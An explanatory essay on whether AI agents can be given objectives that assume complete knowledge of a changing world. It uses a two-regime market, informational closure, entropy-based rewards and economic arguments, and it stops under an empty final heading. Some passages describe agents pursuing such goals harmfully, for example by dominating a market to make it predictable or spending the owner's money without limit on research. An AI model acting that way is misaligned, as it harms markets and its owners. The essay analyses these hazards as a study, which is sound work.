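# Can AI agents be given objectives that assume complete knowledge of a changing world?

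## What does it mean for an objective to assume complete information?

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its designers set its goal with an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the agent looks for actions that increase that number. The outcome can be the money in an account at the end of the year, or it can be a state of knowledge. For example, someone might tell a trading agent to understand the market completely, to eliminate uncertainty, or to predict prices accurately in every regime (set of market conditions).

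The goal of complete understanding assumes that a finite set of facts moves prices and that one agent could know them all. An agent can eliminate uncertainty only if all uncertainty comes from missing evidence. It can predict accurately in every regime only if it has already met every regime or could recognize a new one from those it has met. An agent can fully meet any of these goals only if its model of the world already contains everything that affects the outcome. Such goals are closure-assuming objectives, named after a concept from systems theory that the rest of this section explains.

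Most goals do not assume complete information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) begins by observing that an agent with a perfect world model could, ignoring limits on computation, look up the result of every action and take the best one. But an agent that takes the best action need not have a perfect model, since some tasks don't require one. For example, a fund can beat inflation for a year even if its managers know very little about why prices moved.

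### A market with two regimes

The running example is a small invented market with two regimes, calm and turbulent. A regime is a period in which the environment's rules stay roughly fixed. Prices move little in the calm regime and a lot in the turbulent one. Each night, the market has a 5% chance of switching to the other regime, so each stretch in one regime lasts 20 days on average, and over the long run the market spends half its days in each. This market is a non-stationary environment, meaning that its rules or probabilities change over time, but it is a mild case because the 5% chance never changes.

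The agent sees prices but not the regime, so it has to work with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. After a week of small price moves, its belief might be 90% calm and 10% turbulent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats a hidden true state as the normal case, in which an agent needs an internal belief and a way to update it to behave competently. It also cites recent critics who hold that a world model only needs to simulate the possibilities an agent could act on, not reproduce the world exhaustively.

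Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits, and is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible states. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands on the same side, which has an entropy of zero. The 90/10 belief about the market has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. Tomorrow's price move offers a good deal of it when the agent cannot tell which regime the market is in, and much less when the agent is nearly sure.

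Uncertainty is epistemic if more evidence could remove it and aleatoric if no evidence could. Whether the market was turbulent today is an epistemic question, which a longer price record would help to settle, while whether it will switch tonight is an aleatoric one. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) draws the same distinction with games, where a player who practices enough should learn the effect of every move, but the dice stay random. In the two-regime market, even an agent that knew the market was calm today could give only a 95% chance that it will be calm tomorrow and a 67% chance that it will be calm ten days from now. The agent's uncertainty therefore can't fall below a minimum, which the next section works out.

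### Informational closure

In the older sense, a closed system is an isolated one. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Closed System* defines it as a system without input, whose behavior an observer can explain entirely by what is inside it. Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) remark in *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems* that arguably only the whole universe is closed in this strict sense.

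Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a weaker condition in 2006, in a paper called *Information and closure in systems theory*. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, restate it. Write Sₙ for the present state of the system, Eₙ for the present state of its environment, and Sₙ₊₁ for the system's next state. The system is informationally closed when

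I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ) = 0.

The left side is a conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits the environment's present state adds to a forecast of the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. It is zero when the system is closed, and larger values mean the system is further from closure. Closure is therefore a matter of degree, which Bertschinger presents in *Autonomy and closure* as a main advantage of the formal version.

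Suppose a system consists of a thermostat and the room it heats, and the room is either warm or cold each hour. When the room is cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, and an hour later the room is warm. When the room is warm, the thermostat turns the heater off, and an hour later the room is cold. If the room is sealed, its present state determines its next one. Knowing the weather outside then doesn't help predict the next state, so the conditional mutual information between the weather and the next state, given the present state, is zero.

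Suppose the room also has a window, and each hour a neighbor tosses a coin to decide whether it will be open during the next hour. A cold room warms up only if the window is closed, because the heater can't warm it with the window open. A warm room turns cold either way. Knowing the window's position therefore gives no information about the next state when the room is warm, but one full bit when it is cold, because it then determines the next state. Over many hours the room is cold two-thirds of the time, so the window provides an average of two-thirds of a bit per hour and the system is not closed.

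Suppose instead that the window opens every other hour and that the thermostat contains a clock set to that timetable. Outside air still chills the room, but the system's present state now includes the time, which determines whether the window is open, so the conditional mutual information is zero again. Closure therefore requires, as Krakauer and colleagues put it, that the system can predict all the influences that reach it from the environment, not that it is causally independent of the environment. Chang and colleagues call closure trivial in the sealed room and non-trivial in this case, because the thermostat with the clock carries information about its surroundings. They also describe a simpler way to achieve non-trivial closure, in which a system copies its sensor readings, but this works only when the readings are predictable, and in realistic cases they usually are not.

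A closed system can still be uncertain. If the heater in the sealed room failed at random half the time, for reasons nobody could observe beforehand, the next state would be uncertain. The system would still be closed, because nothing outside the room would help predict that state. Shadab and colleagues make the general point that closure does not require complete predictability. The goal of eliminating uncertainty therefore requires more than closure does. A complete model of the two-regime market would still leave the nightly 5%.

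An agent also cannot reliably get closure by including more in the system. Counting the window as part of the drafty room's system removes the two-thirds of a bit, because the window's position is now inside. But the window's next position depends on the neighbor's coin, which adds a full bit every hour, so the larger system is further from closure than the smaller one was. Krakauer and colleagues derive the general rule that enlarging a system makes it more closed only if the information flow brought inside is larger than the new flow into the added part. In the same way, a market model that adds the central bank becomes exposed to everything that moves the central bank.

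### From systems to an agent's model

Asking whether an agent's model of the world is closed extends the original use of the term, but the extension has some precedent. The 2006 paper was already concerned with cognitive systems, on the assumption that they could reduce the information flowing in "by modeling the environment" (quoted in Biehl and Kanai, 2020, *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*). Later work has moved the idea further from organisms and their surroundings. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies it to levels of description. The result of the command c = a + b depends on a and b and not on the electrons in the transistors, so the program forms a closed level above the hardware. The review *Emergence* (2025) likewise explains informational closure as the ability to predict a system at the large scale without extra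 information about the small scale. The question therefore matters even though no agent could know everything, because a closed model can leave out nearly everything, provided that what it leaves out makes no difference to the outcome.

For an agent, then, the condition becomes

I(Oₙ₊₁ ; Wₙ | Mₙ) = 0,

where Mₙ is the agent's model at present, Wₙ is the rest of the world at present, and Oₙ₊₁ is the outcome that the objective scores. Nothing out in the world would improve the forecast that the model already gives.

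Replacing the system's next state with an outcome changes which agents can count as informationally closed, as a result from Biehl and Kanai shows. They studied a learner that watches independent draws from a fixed random source, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and keeps a count of each result. With enough data, its estimate of the bias becomes correct. But every toss changes the count in a way that the old count could not have predicted, so the flow of information into the learner stays equal to the entropy of a single toss, which is one bit for a fair coin. The learner therefore never becomes informationally closed in the 2006 sense. It does approach closure under the condition on outcomes, because once it knows the bias, no present fact about the coin improves its forecast of the next toss. The 2006 condition would rule out every agent that keeps receiving new information,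 while the condition on outcomes rules out only agents whose models leave out something that matters.

### Four ways closure fails

In a real market, or most other settings where people would want an agent, the model can omit something important in at least four ways.

- Outside variables intervene. A regulator bans short selling, or a war closes a shipping route, and prices move for a reason that the model does not track.
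- The rules drift. The nightly chance of a switch creeps up from 5% to 20%, and a model that fitted last year's data is now wrong, although every quantity in it is still the relevant one.
- Others react to the agent. A large fund sells because it expects turbulence, other traders see the orders and sell too, and the turbulence arrives. To be closed, the fund's model would have to contain the other traders' responses to the fund.
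- Events occur that the model has no name for. Economists know these as unforeseen contingencies.

The last of these differs from the rest because entropy does not measure it. Entropy is a sum over the states the agent has listed, and a missing state contributes nothing to it. A belief can therefore have an entropy of zero bits just before an event the agent never conceived of. Samothrakis and colleagues call this Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, and illustrate it with a chess game in which the rook suddenly begins to move like a bishop. More practice at ordinary chess would not have helped, because the player did not know which games were possible or which one it was playing.

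Economists have argued over closed models for decades. Chick (2004), in *On Open Systems*, blames attachment to closed-system theorizing for part of economics' distance from reality and recommends open systems with "partial and temporary closures". *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems* describes a harsher position, which Lawson brought into economics from the philosophy of science. On that view, economic models create regularities artificially, and if the social world is irregular, treating it as closed creates a damaging gap between what exists and what we can learn about it from the model.

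As Shadab and colleagues point out, engineers often treat open systems as closed, for instance in thermodynamics, and the approximation works well. This justifies the assumption in models but not in objectives. An engineer who models a boiler as closed can drop the assumption when gauge readings contradict it, but a word like "completely" or "every" in an objective makes the assumption part of the goal.

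### Four tests for an objective

Whether to give an agent a goal of this kind depends on four things: whether anyone can write the goal as a function the agent could compute, whether an agent can reach it, whether anyone can check that the agent has reached it, and whether an agent can pursue it without doing harm.

A goal is often easier to state than to achieve. An agent in the two-regime market could be told to "bring the entropy of your belief about tomorrow's regime to zero," but no accurate forecaster can do this, because the market has a 5% chance of switching regimes each night.

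A check of an agent's knowledge can fail even when the agent has learned as much as any agent could. Suppose one agent has exactly the right model of the two-regime market, and another has a model with no turbulent regime. About one calm spell in 21 lasts 60 days or longer. An examiner who compares the two agents' forecasts during such a spell will score the wrong model higher, since it predicts calm with full confidence every day and is right every day. More data would expose this error, but not an error about a regime that has yet to occur. There is also a limit to what an examiner can infer from the observations alone. Biehl and Kanai tried to use a measure of closure, computed from the sequence of observations, as a sign of how much their learner had gained from the latest one. This failed in general because the same sequence always gives the same reading, while the actual gain depends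 on what the learner believed before it started.

The thermostat example shows how pursuing informational closure can cause harm. The quickest way to make the drafty room informationally closed is to nail the window shut. This reduces the conditional mutual information to zero, which is easy to check, but the people inside lose their fresh air. Similarly, *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2023) reports that networks of simulated neurons that avoid stimuli can become informationally closed. A trading agent with enough money could also make a market easier to predict by dominating it.

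The later tests matter even if an objective fails an early one. An agent that can never bring its entropy to zero will still take whatever action lowers it each day, and those actions can do damage.

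## Can "eliminate uncertainty" be written as an objective function?

Eliminating uncertainty can be written as an objective function. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, so a designer can tell an agent to minimize entropy. However, designers usually attach rewards to states of the world, and uncertainty is a property of the agent's belief about those states.

### Why a reward on states is not enough

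Researchers usually describe an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The agent updates its belief about the state after every observation and looks for the actions with the largest expected total reward.

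Because the agent doesn't know the state, the reward it expects from an action is an average over the states, weighted by its belief b:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a).

Entropy is not linear in the belief, but an action's expected reward is. For example, suppose an action in the two-regime market earns x when the market is calm and y when it is turbulent. An agent certain of calm has the belief (1, 0) and expects to earn x, and an agent certain of turbulence has the belief (0, 1) and expects to earn y. An agent with the belief (0.5, 0.5) expects to earn (x + y)/2, whatever x and y are.

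No values of x and y make the expected reward equal the negative of the entropy for all three beliefs. Both certain beliefs have zero entropy, so x and y must both be 0. The belief (0.5, 0.5) then also earns 0, but its entropy is 1 bit, so it should earn −1. Changing the scale doesn't help, because any state reward that makes the two certain beliefs equally good makes complete ignorance equally good too.

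Rewarding observations instead of states runs into the same problem, because a designer can trivially rewrite an observation reward as a state reward (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021, *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*). In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) give the example of a search for a hidden object. An agent that has checked every location but one knows where the object is, even though its last observation was just another empty location. A designer could put the agent's whole history into the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly.

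Ordinary rewards can still favor certainty if the agent has an extra action, naming the regime, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent with the belief (1, 0) or (0, 1) then expects a reward of 1, and an agent with the belief (0.5, 0.5) expects 0.5. The expected reward for each answer is still linear in the belief, but the agent chooses the better answer, so its expected reward follows the higher of two crossing lines. This makes a V shape that is highest when the agent is certain of either regime. Medical diagnosis has this form, since it ends with the doctor's best guess. According to Thomas and colleagues, a general framework built on ordinary rewards is provably equivalent to rewarding the belief with any convex function made of straight pieces. Rewarding guesses requires somebody to know the true regime in order to mark the answers.

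### Rewarding the belief directly

Araya-López and colleagues dropped the restriction to state rewards. In their ρPOMDP the reward ρ(b, a) can be any function of the belief, and their leading example is

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. This is the entropy with its sign reversed, plus a constant that makes total ignorance worth zero. In the two-regime market it runs from 0 at (0.5, 0.5) to 1 at either certainty. So the first version of "eliminate uncertainty" takes one line to write.

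They also raise an objection to their own idea, that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem should reward that instead. They answer that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance or the exploration of an unknown area, where nobody yet knows how to react to what turns up. I think this answer is weaker for a trading agent, whose owners know what they want the information for.

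A ρPOMDP is harder to solve than to write down. Standard POMDP methods rely on the value of a belief (the total reward an agent can expect from there on) being a convex function made of flat pieces. Araya-López and colleagues proved that the value stays convex if the belief reward is convex, as negative entropy is. Negative entropy is curved, so they approximate it from below with tangents. In the market, the tangent at a belief of q in calm is the expected value of a payment of log₂ q if the market is calm and log₂(1 − q) if it is turbulent. With tangents at 10%, 50% and 90%, the highest line is never more than about 0.16 bits below the true curve, and more tangents bring it closer. Near certainty, which the agent is trying to reach, the entropy curve becomes infinitely steep, so the proof that the error stays bounded needed special care.

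Later work has made such problems more practical to solve. Thomas and colleagues plan by simulating many possible futures, which allows rewards that are not convex, and they proved that the method converges when the reward is continuous. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) handle states that vary continuously, such as a robot's position, in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*. Their planner represents a belief by a set of sample points, and common entropy estimates take four times as much computation when the number of points doubles. They update the old estimate as points arrive instead of starting again, which reduces the computation by orders of magnitude, and they prove that the planner's beliefs become more accurate the longer it runs.

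A planner can work out the value of only some beliefs, so it needs a bound on how steeply the value changes between them. For problems without an end date, earlier results gave a bound only for discount factors below 0.5. With daily discounting at 0.5, a reward ten days away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward today. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) proves a bound for every discount factor below 1, so the guarantees now cover planners that plan much further ahead. Entropy itself is too steep for the theorem, but a function made of straight pieces can again approximate it as closely as desired.

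A designer who wants both profit and information has to decide how much weight to give information. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) derive a weight from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process of inference. The weight is exactly 1 when information is measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On an 8-by-8 grid task, their agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a planner without the information term. But their agent explored too much on a test problem where the penalty for a wrong answer was only as large as the reward for a right one. Their proof covers problems in which gathering information doesn't change the hidden state, so it doesn't establish the right weight for a market whose regime can change overnight.

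### Three formulas

A designer could tell the agent to minimize the entropy of its belief, to maximize information gain, or to seek surprising observations, on the theory that an agent learns most from what it did not expect. These objectives can lead to very different behavior.

Suppose an agent thinks the market's nightly chance of switching is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. It can open a file that contains the true figure, or it can watch a machine that prints a random number from 1 to 16. The surprise of an observation is −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned to it.

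| Formula | Open the file | Watch the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the belief afterwards (lower is better) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected surprise (higher is better) | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Expected information gain (higher is better) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The surprise-seeking agent keeps watching the machine because each new number is as surprising as the last. The other two formulas score the file higher.

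An identity explains the disagreement. Let w(ν) be the probability the agent gives to hypothesis ν, and let ξ be its overall forecast, which averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses. Then

Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) Ent(ν).

The left side is the expected surprise. The first sum is the expected information gain, where KL(ν‖ξ) measures, in bits, how much hypothesis ν's forecast differs from the average forecast. The second sum is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The file's 1 bit is all information gain, and the machine's 4 bits are all randomness.

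Orseau proposed the first agents of this kind in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by maximizing reward, and wanted an agent that needed no teacher to hand out rewards. The 2011 agents seek observations to which ξ gives a low probability. This works in a world without chance, because the second sum in the identity is then zero and all surprise is information. In a world with chance, a rich enough source of noise can keep the agent watching it indefinitely, which is known as the noisy-television problem. Aslanides, who sets out the formulas side by side in *AIXIJS* (2016), tested this in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. Two surprise-seeking agents got stuck on a noise source and stopped exploring, while an information-seeking agent explored normally.

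Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced that information-seeking agent in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. They proved that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an ordinary Bayesian reward-maximizer generally doesn't learn this, since it learns how good its own policy is and may never find out about the alternatives.

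A formula that can be written down may still not be computable. In the most general version, the hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. Leike and Hutter proved that, for agents with a finite lifetime, a program can produce successive answers that approach a nearly optimal policy, but nobody running it can tell when the answer has become good. For an exactly optimal policy, they showed only that a computer could approach it with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A short list of hypotheses avoids this difficulty.

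### When there is only so much to learn

If an agent's belief about a fixed question has entropy H₀ at the start, H₁ after the first observation and H₂ after the second, the information gains are H₀ − H₁ and H₁ − H₂, which sum to H₀ − H₂. After n observations the total gain is H₀ − Hₙ. Entropy is never negative, so the total can never exceed H₀.

The agent choosing between 5% and 20% therefore has 1 bit to gain, no matter how many years it watches the market. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, it would have about 10 bits. In one version of Aslanides's maze, the agent doesn't know only which square contains a reward dispenser, and 100 squares allow at most 6.6 bits. A single observation can make an agent less sure than before, but the gain it expects from an observation is never negative. Because the sum of these expected gains has a ceiling, they have to shrink toward zero. Here "eliminate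 uncertainty" is a sensible instruction, and an agent that follows it approaches the point where it has nothing left to learn.

The agent may not reach zero entropy, however. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can refute. The market equivalent is a nightly chance of 5% until the end of next year and 20% after that. Until then, it gives the same forecasts as a permanent 5%. If only those two hypotheses are left, the agent can't learn this year which is true, so its entropy stays above zero.

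The ceiling also depends on the prior (the agent's starting belief) having finite entropy. Any prior over a finite list of hypotheses does. The standard prior over all computable environments halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. This prior has infinite entropy, so the argument gives no ceiling in that case.

### What remains in the two-regime market

So far the uncertainty has been about something that stays put. The market's regime does not. Let p be the agent's probability that the market is calm today, and ε the chance of a switch tonight. The market will be calm tomorrow if it is calm now and stays calm, or if it is turbulent now and switches, so the probability is

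p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + ε − 2pε.

*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression in a model of foraging animals, where the better of two food sources changes with a fixed probability.

Suppose somebody tells the agent, truthfully, that the market is calm today. Then p = 1, and with ε = 0.05 the probability of calm tomorrow is 1 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.95. The entropy of that forecast is

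H = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.

This is the minimum. The agent already knows today's regime and the exact chance of a switch, so no observation made today can bring the entropy below 0.286 bits. If the agent is only 90% sure that today is calm, its forecast of calm tomorrow is 86% and the entropy rises to 0.58 bits. If it has no idea about today, the entropy is 1 bit. Entropy also rises for forecasts further ahead. The chance of calm ten days from now is 67%, as the previous section noted, which gives an entropy of 0.91 bits.

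There is also no longer a limit on how much the agent can learn. Each day it gains 0.286 bits on average by finding out the current regime, and each night the possibility of a switch adds the same amount of uncertainty about the next day. Over a trading year of 250 days, the agent gains about 72 bits, compared with the single bit that separates a 5% market from a 20% one. Even after it has learned the market's rules, it has to keep finding out the current regime.

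When an agent is learning a fixed fact, as with the file, minimizing the entropy of its belief and maximizing information gain lead to the same choice of observation, because the entropy before the observation is already settled. In a changing market, the two objectives can conflict. If the nightly chance of a switch rose from 5% to 50%, each day's regime would supply a full bit of information, so an agent that maximized information about the regime would score better, while one that minimized its entropy about tomorrow would score worse. A designer who treats the two formulas as equivalent ways to write "eliminate uncertainty" could therefore get opposite preferences about what the market should be like, depending on which one they use.

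An objective that an agent can never complete may still be useful. Barendregt and colleagues compared simulated foragers that maximized reward with ones that maximized information, defined as what feedback added to the forecast a forager could make without it. The reward-maximizers collected slightly more reward on average, but the information-maximizers had more consistent results.

### The model behind the number

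The figure of 0.286 bits is correct because the agent's model has the right chance of a switch. Entropy depends only on the agent's belief, so a wrong model also gives an entropy value. For example, three agents might all know today's regime but assume different chances of a switch each night, when the true chance is 5%.

| Chance the agent assumes | Entropy of its forecast | Average surprise at the actual regime |
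|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.346 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | infinite |

An objective that minimizes entropy ranks the agent that assumes 0% first and the accurate agent last. The final column ranks them correctly because it compares each forecast with the regime that actually followed. The surprise in the last row is infinite because that agent assigned zero probability to a switch, and a switch eventually happens. A designer would therefore do better to score forecasts against outcomes than to reward confidence, but this again requires someone who can observe the true regime.

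The knowledge-seeking agents have this problem too. Aslanides describes the one strong assumption behind the thesis's Bayesian agents, that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Without that assumption, the ceiling of H₀ bits still holds, but an agent can use up all its information gain and settle on a false hypothesis.

Scoring against outcomes doesn't deal with unforeseen contingencies either. If a cyberattack closed the exchange for a week, even the agent that assumed 5% would have given that event no probability. Its entropy the evening before would have been 0.286 bits, as on any other evening.

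## Can "understand the market completely" be written as an objective function?

A designer can write an objective for answering a particular question about a market, but "understand the market completely" doesn't specify a question. Economists also have several reasons to doubt that any model could answer every question about a market.

### Understanding is relative to a question

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, defines understanding precisely enough to turn it into a formula. He wrote the paper for the August 2026 symposium at Jackson Hole, an annual meeting of central bankers. On his definition, a question has three parts: a quantity a to work out, a class 𝓘 of interventions and regime changes under which the answer must stay valid, and a tolerance τ within which two answers count as the same. A model M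 understands the question if

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ τ

for every intervention i in 𝓘 and every correct refinement M′ of M. A refinement adds deeper detail, such as the cause of something that M takes as given. So a model understands a question if no further correct detail would move its answer by more than the tolerance.

For example, suppose the quantity is the long-run share of days that the two-regime market spends in turbulence, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Model M contains only the 5% nightly chance of a switch in either direction, so its answer is 50%. A refinement M′ adds that calm spells end when funds that trade with borrowed money have to sell. This depends on the exchange's margin requirement, the share of a purchase that traders must pay with their own money. If the exchange doubled the requirement, the nightly chance of a calm market turning turbulent would fall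 from 5% to 2%, while the chance of turbulence ending would stay at 5%.

If 𝓘 covers only the present margin requirement, M′ also answers 50%, so M understands the question even though it contains nothing about why the market switches. If 𝓘 includes a doubling of the requirement, M still answers 50%, but M′ answers 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 29%. The gap is about 21 percentage points, so M doesn't understand this second question.

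A model can therefore leave out a lot and still pass. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899. Scientists didn't learn how it works until 1971, and the discovery did not change how doctors prescribed it.

Brunnermeier calls his definition falsifiable rather than certifiable. M′ is enough to prove that M doesn't understand the second question. But no test can prove that a model understands a question, because the condition covers every correct refinement, including those nobody has thought of. Even after M′ replaces M, somebody might discover that funds borrow abroad when the requirement rises at home, so that turbulence hardly falls. The price record may not help either, since M and M′ make identical forecasts while the exchange keeps the same requirement.

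### Why "completely" names no target

A designer who accepts these limits can still write a usable objective. They would choose the quantity, list the interventions, collect the known refinements, and score the agent's model by the largest gap between its answers and those of the refinements. This score can be computed, and a small gap means that the agent understands the question as far as anyone can currently tell.

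"Understand the market completely" gives the designer no quantity, interventions or tolerance to put into the formula. The designer could include every quantity and every possible intervention, and set the tolerance to zero. The agent's model would then have to match every correct refinement on everything, so it would have to contain whatever affects any outcome. That is a closure-assuming objective, and nobody could compute it without a list of all the questions.

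Another fix, rewarding the agent for each question it understands, would let it collect points on trivial questions, such as whether the price will be above zero at each minute of tomorrow. To prevent this, the designer would have to weight the questions, and the definition provides no weights. The definition does rank one agent above another if it understands everything the other does and more. But if one agent understands how oil prices respond to a war and another understands how bond prices respond to an election, neither understands the market better unless someone decides how much each question matters.

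Even a designer who settled the weights would still rely on assumptions that economists dispute: that prices already reflect what there is to know, that one agent could collect whatever prices leave out, that the market's rules stay the same when someone intervenes, and that the agent's list of possible events is complete.

### Prices that reveal everything

The easiest way to understand a market would be to read its prices. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices fully reflect all available information. If so, a model containing only the price would be informationally closed, since no other available fact would improve its forecast of the asset's return.

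In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that a market price cannot reveal everything informed traders know if information costs money. Suppose it did. A trader who pays for research could stop paying, read the price and do just as well, so every informed trader would stop. But then the price would reflect no research, and a trader could profit by buying some if it were cheap enough. Someone would start paying again, and the price would again reveal what they learned. No number of informed traders is stable, including zero, so the market has no equilibrium.

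An equilibrium does exist if something besides traders' information also moves the price. In their model, a risky asset returns u = θ + e. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn e in advance. The supply of the asset varies randomly. A high price could mean that informed traders have good news or that supply is low, and traders who haven't paid can't tell which. Informed traders can therefore earn enough to cover the cost of research. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks, until paying and not paying are equally attractive.

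At that point, the fraction of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

(exp(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of e. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price hides about 10.5% of the variation. If research becomes ten times cheaper, the figure falls to about 1%, as long as some traders still choose not to pay. The amount of random supply doesn't appear in the formula, because extra noise attracts just enough additional informed traders to cancel its effect.

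The same equilibrium gives the distance from closure. The return's variance given only the price is exp(2ac) times its variance given θ. Because the model uses normal distributions, the conditional mutual information between the return and θ, given the price, is half the logarithm of that ratio. This is ac nats, or about 0.07 bits when ac is 0.05. Cheaper research narrows the gap, but even when it is cheap enough for everyone to buy, random supply keeps the price from fully revealing θ. Trade also dries up at that point, because all traders in the model have the same beliefs. Grossman and Stiglitz said they wanted to redefine market efficiency, not destroy it.

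Under their argument, an agent could still buy all the research on sale. An agent rewarded for profit would stop buying when research cost more than it earned, while one rewarded for complete understanding would keep buying at its owner's expense.

Later economists found conditions under which the paradox disappears. Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that no single trader's decision affects how much the price reveals. *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Muendler, 2007) shows that when the number of investors is finite, those with average portfolios can still want to buy information that the price will fully reveal, provided they can adjust how much they invest. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) lets traders value the asset differently. In the model's equilibrium, the price and a trader's own information together reveal all that matters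 to that trader, and information remains worth buying if the valuations are not too closely correlated.

These replies show that "impossibility" in the 1980 title was too strong as a general claim. They are less helpful than they may seem for an agent that only reads prices. In Vives's market, the agent would lack the private information that each trader combines with the price. In Muendler's, it could learn what the investors know, which is only the information they chose to buy.

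### Knowledge that no one agent can collect

The economists Diamond and Verrecchia pointed out that the 1980 model has a single piece of information, such as a weather forecast, which anyone can observe. Prices in the model pass this information on, but they don't combine what different people know. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that combining what different people know was the central economic problem. He granted that if someone had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be purely a matter of logic, but he denied that one mind could ever have it.

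Hayek argued that much of the knowledge that matters is about particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. A central authority can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

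People can often act well without understanding the market completely. In an example from Hayek, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has failed. The users of tin don't need to know which, since the higher price is enough to make them use less. In Brunnermeier's terms, the price is all they need to understand the question of whether to save tin today. But today's price alone isn't enough to predict next year's, because it doesn't show whether the shortage comes from a failed mine, which may reopen, or a new use, which may last.

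An AI agent could collect much more of this knowledge than a planning board could in 1945. Brunnermeier describes how companies already hand over proprietary knowledge in their prompts. He also notes that people keep tacit, local and private knowledge that may not be in any training data. Some of Hayek's examples concern opportunities that last only briefly, so an agent that had collected everything today would need to collect new knowledge tomorrow.

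### Rules that change with the policy

Even an agent with all the facts would need the rules connecting them to stay the same when someone intervenes. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that they don't. At the time, economists compared policies with large models, whose equations they had estimated from past data and treated as fixed. But the equations summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect, so changing the policy changes the equations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

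One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for business investment. Earlier estimates had implicitly assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is on for one year and off for five, on average. Firms that expect it to end soon have a reason to invest while they can get it. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as under the old assumption, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the ratio somewhat. By Brunnermeier's definition, adding expectations is a refinement that overturns the old model's answer.

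The old model might still forecast well. Lucas accepted that forecasters were successful in the short term, partly because they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, but he denied that this success was evidence that they could predict the effects of new policies. In another of his examples, output rose with inflation in past data because producers partly mistook a general rise in prices for a rise in the relative price of their own goods. A government that permanently raised inflation because of this pattern would gain no lasting output, since producers would come to expect the higher inflation.

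Lucas thought that economists could still predict the effects of policy rules that people know and understand. He doubted that even future models could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. An agent could therefore aim to understand how a market would respond to a stated list of rules, but not how it would respond to every possible intervention.

Brunnermeier argues that AI traders make the problem worse because they adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, and because the usual remedy is unavailable. That remedy requires an economist to model the goals and constraints behind traders' decisions, which nobody can reliably read from a neural network. An AI trader's behavior can also change with its prompts or when its developers retrain it.

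### Events missing from the list

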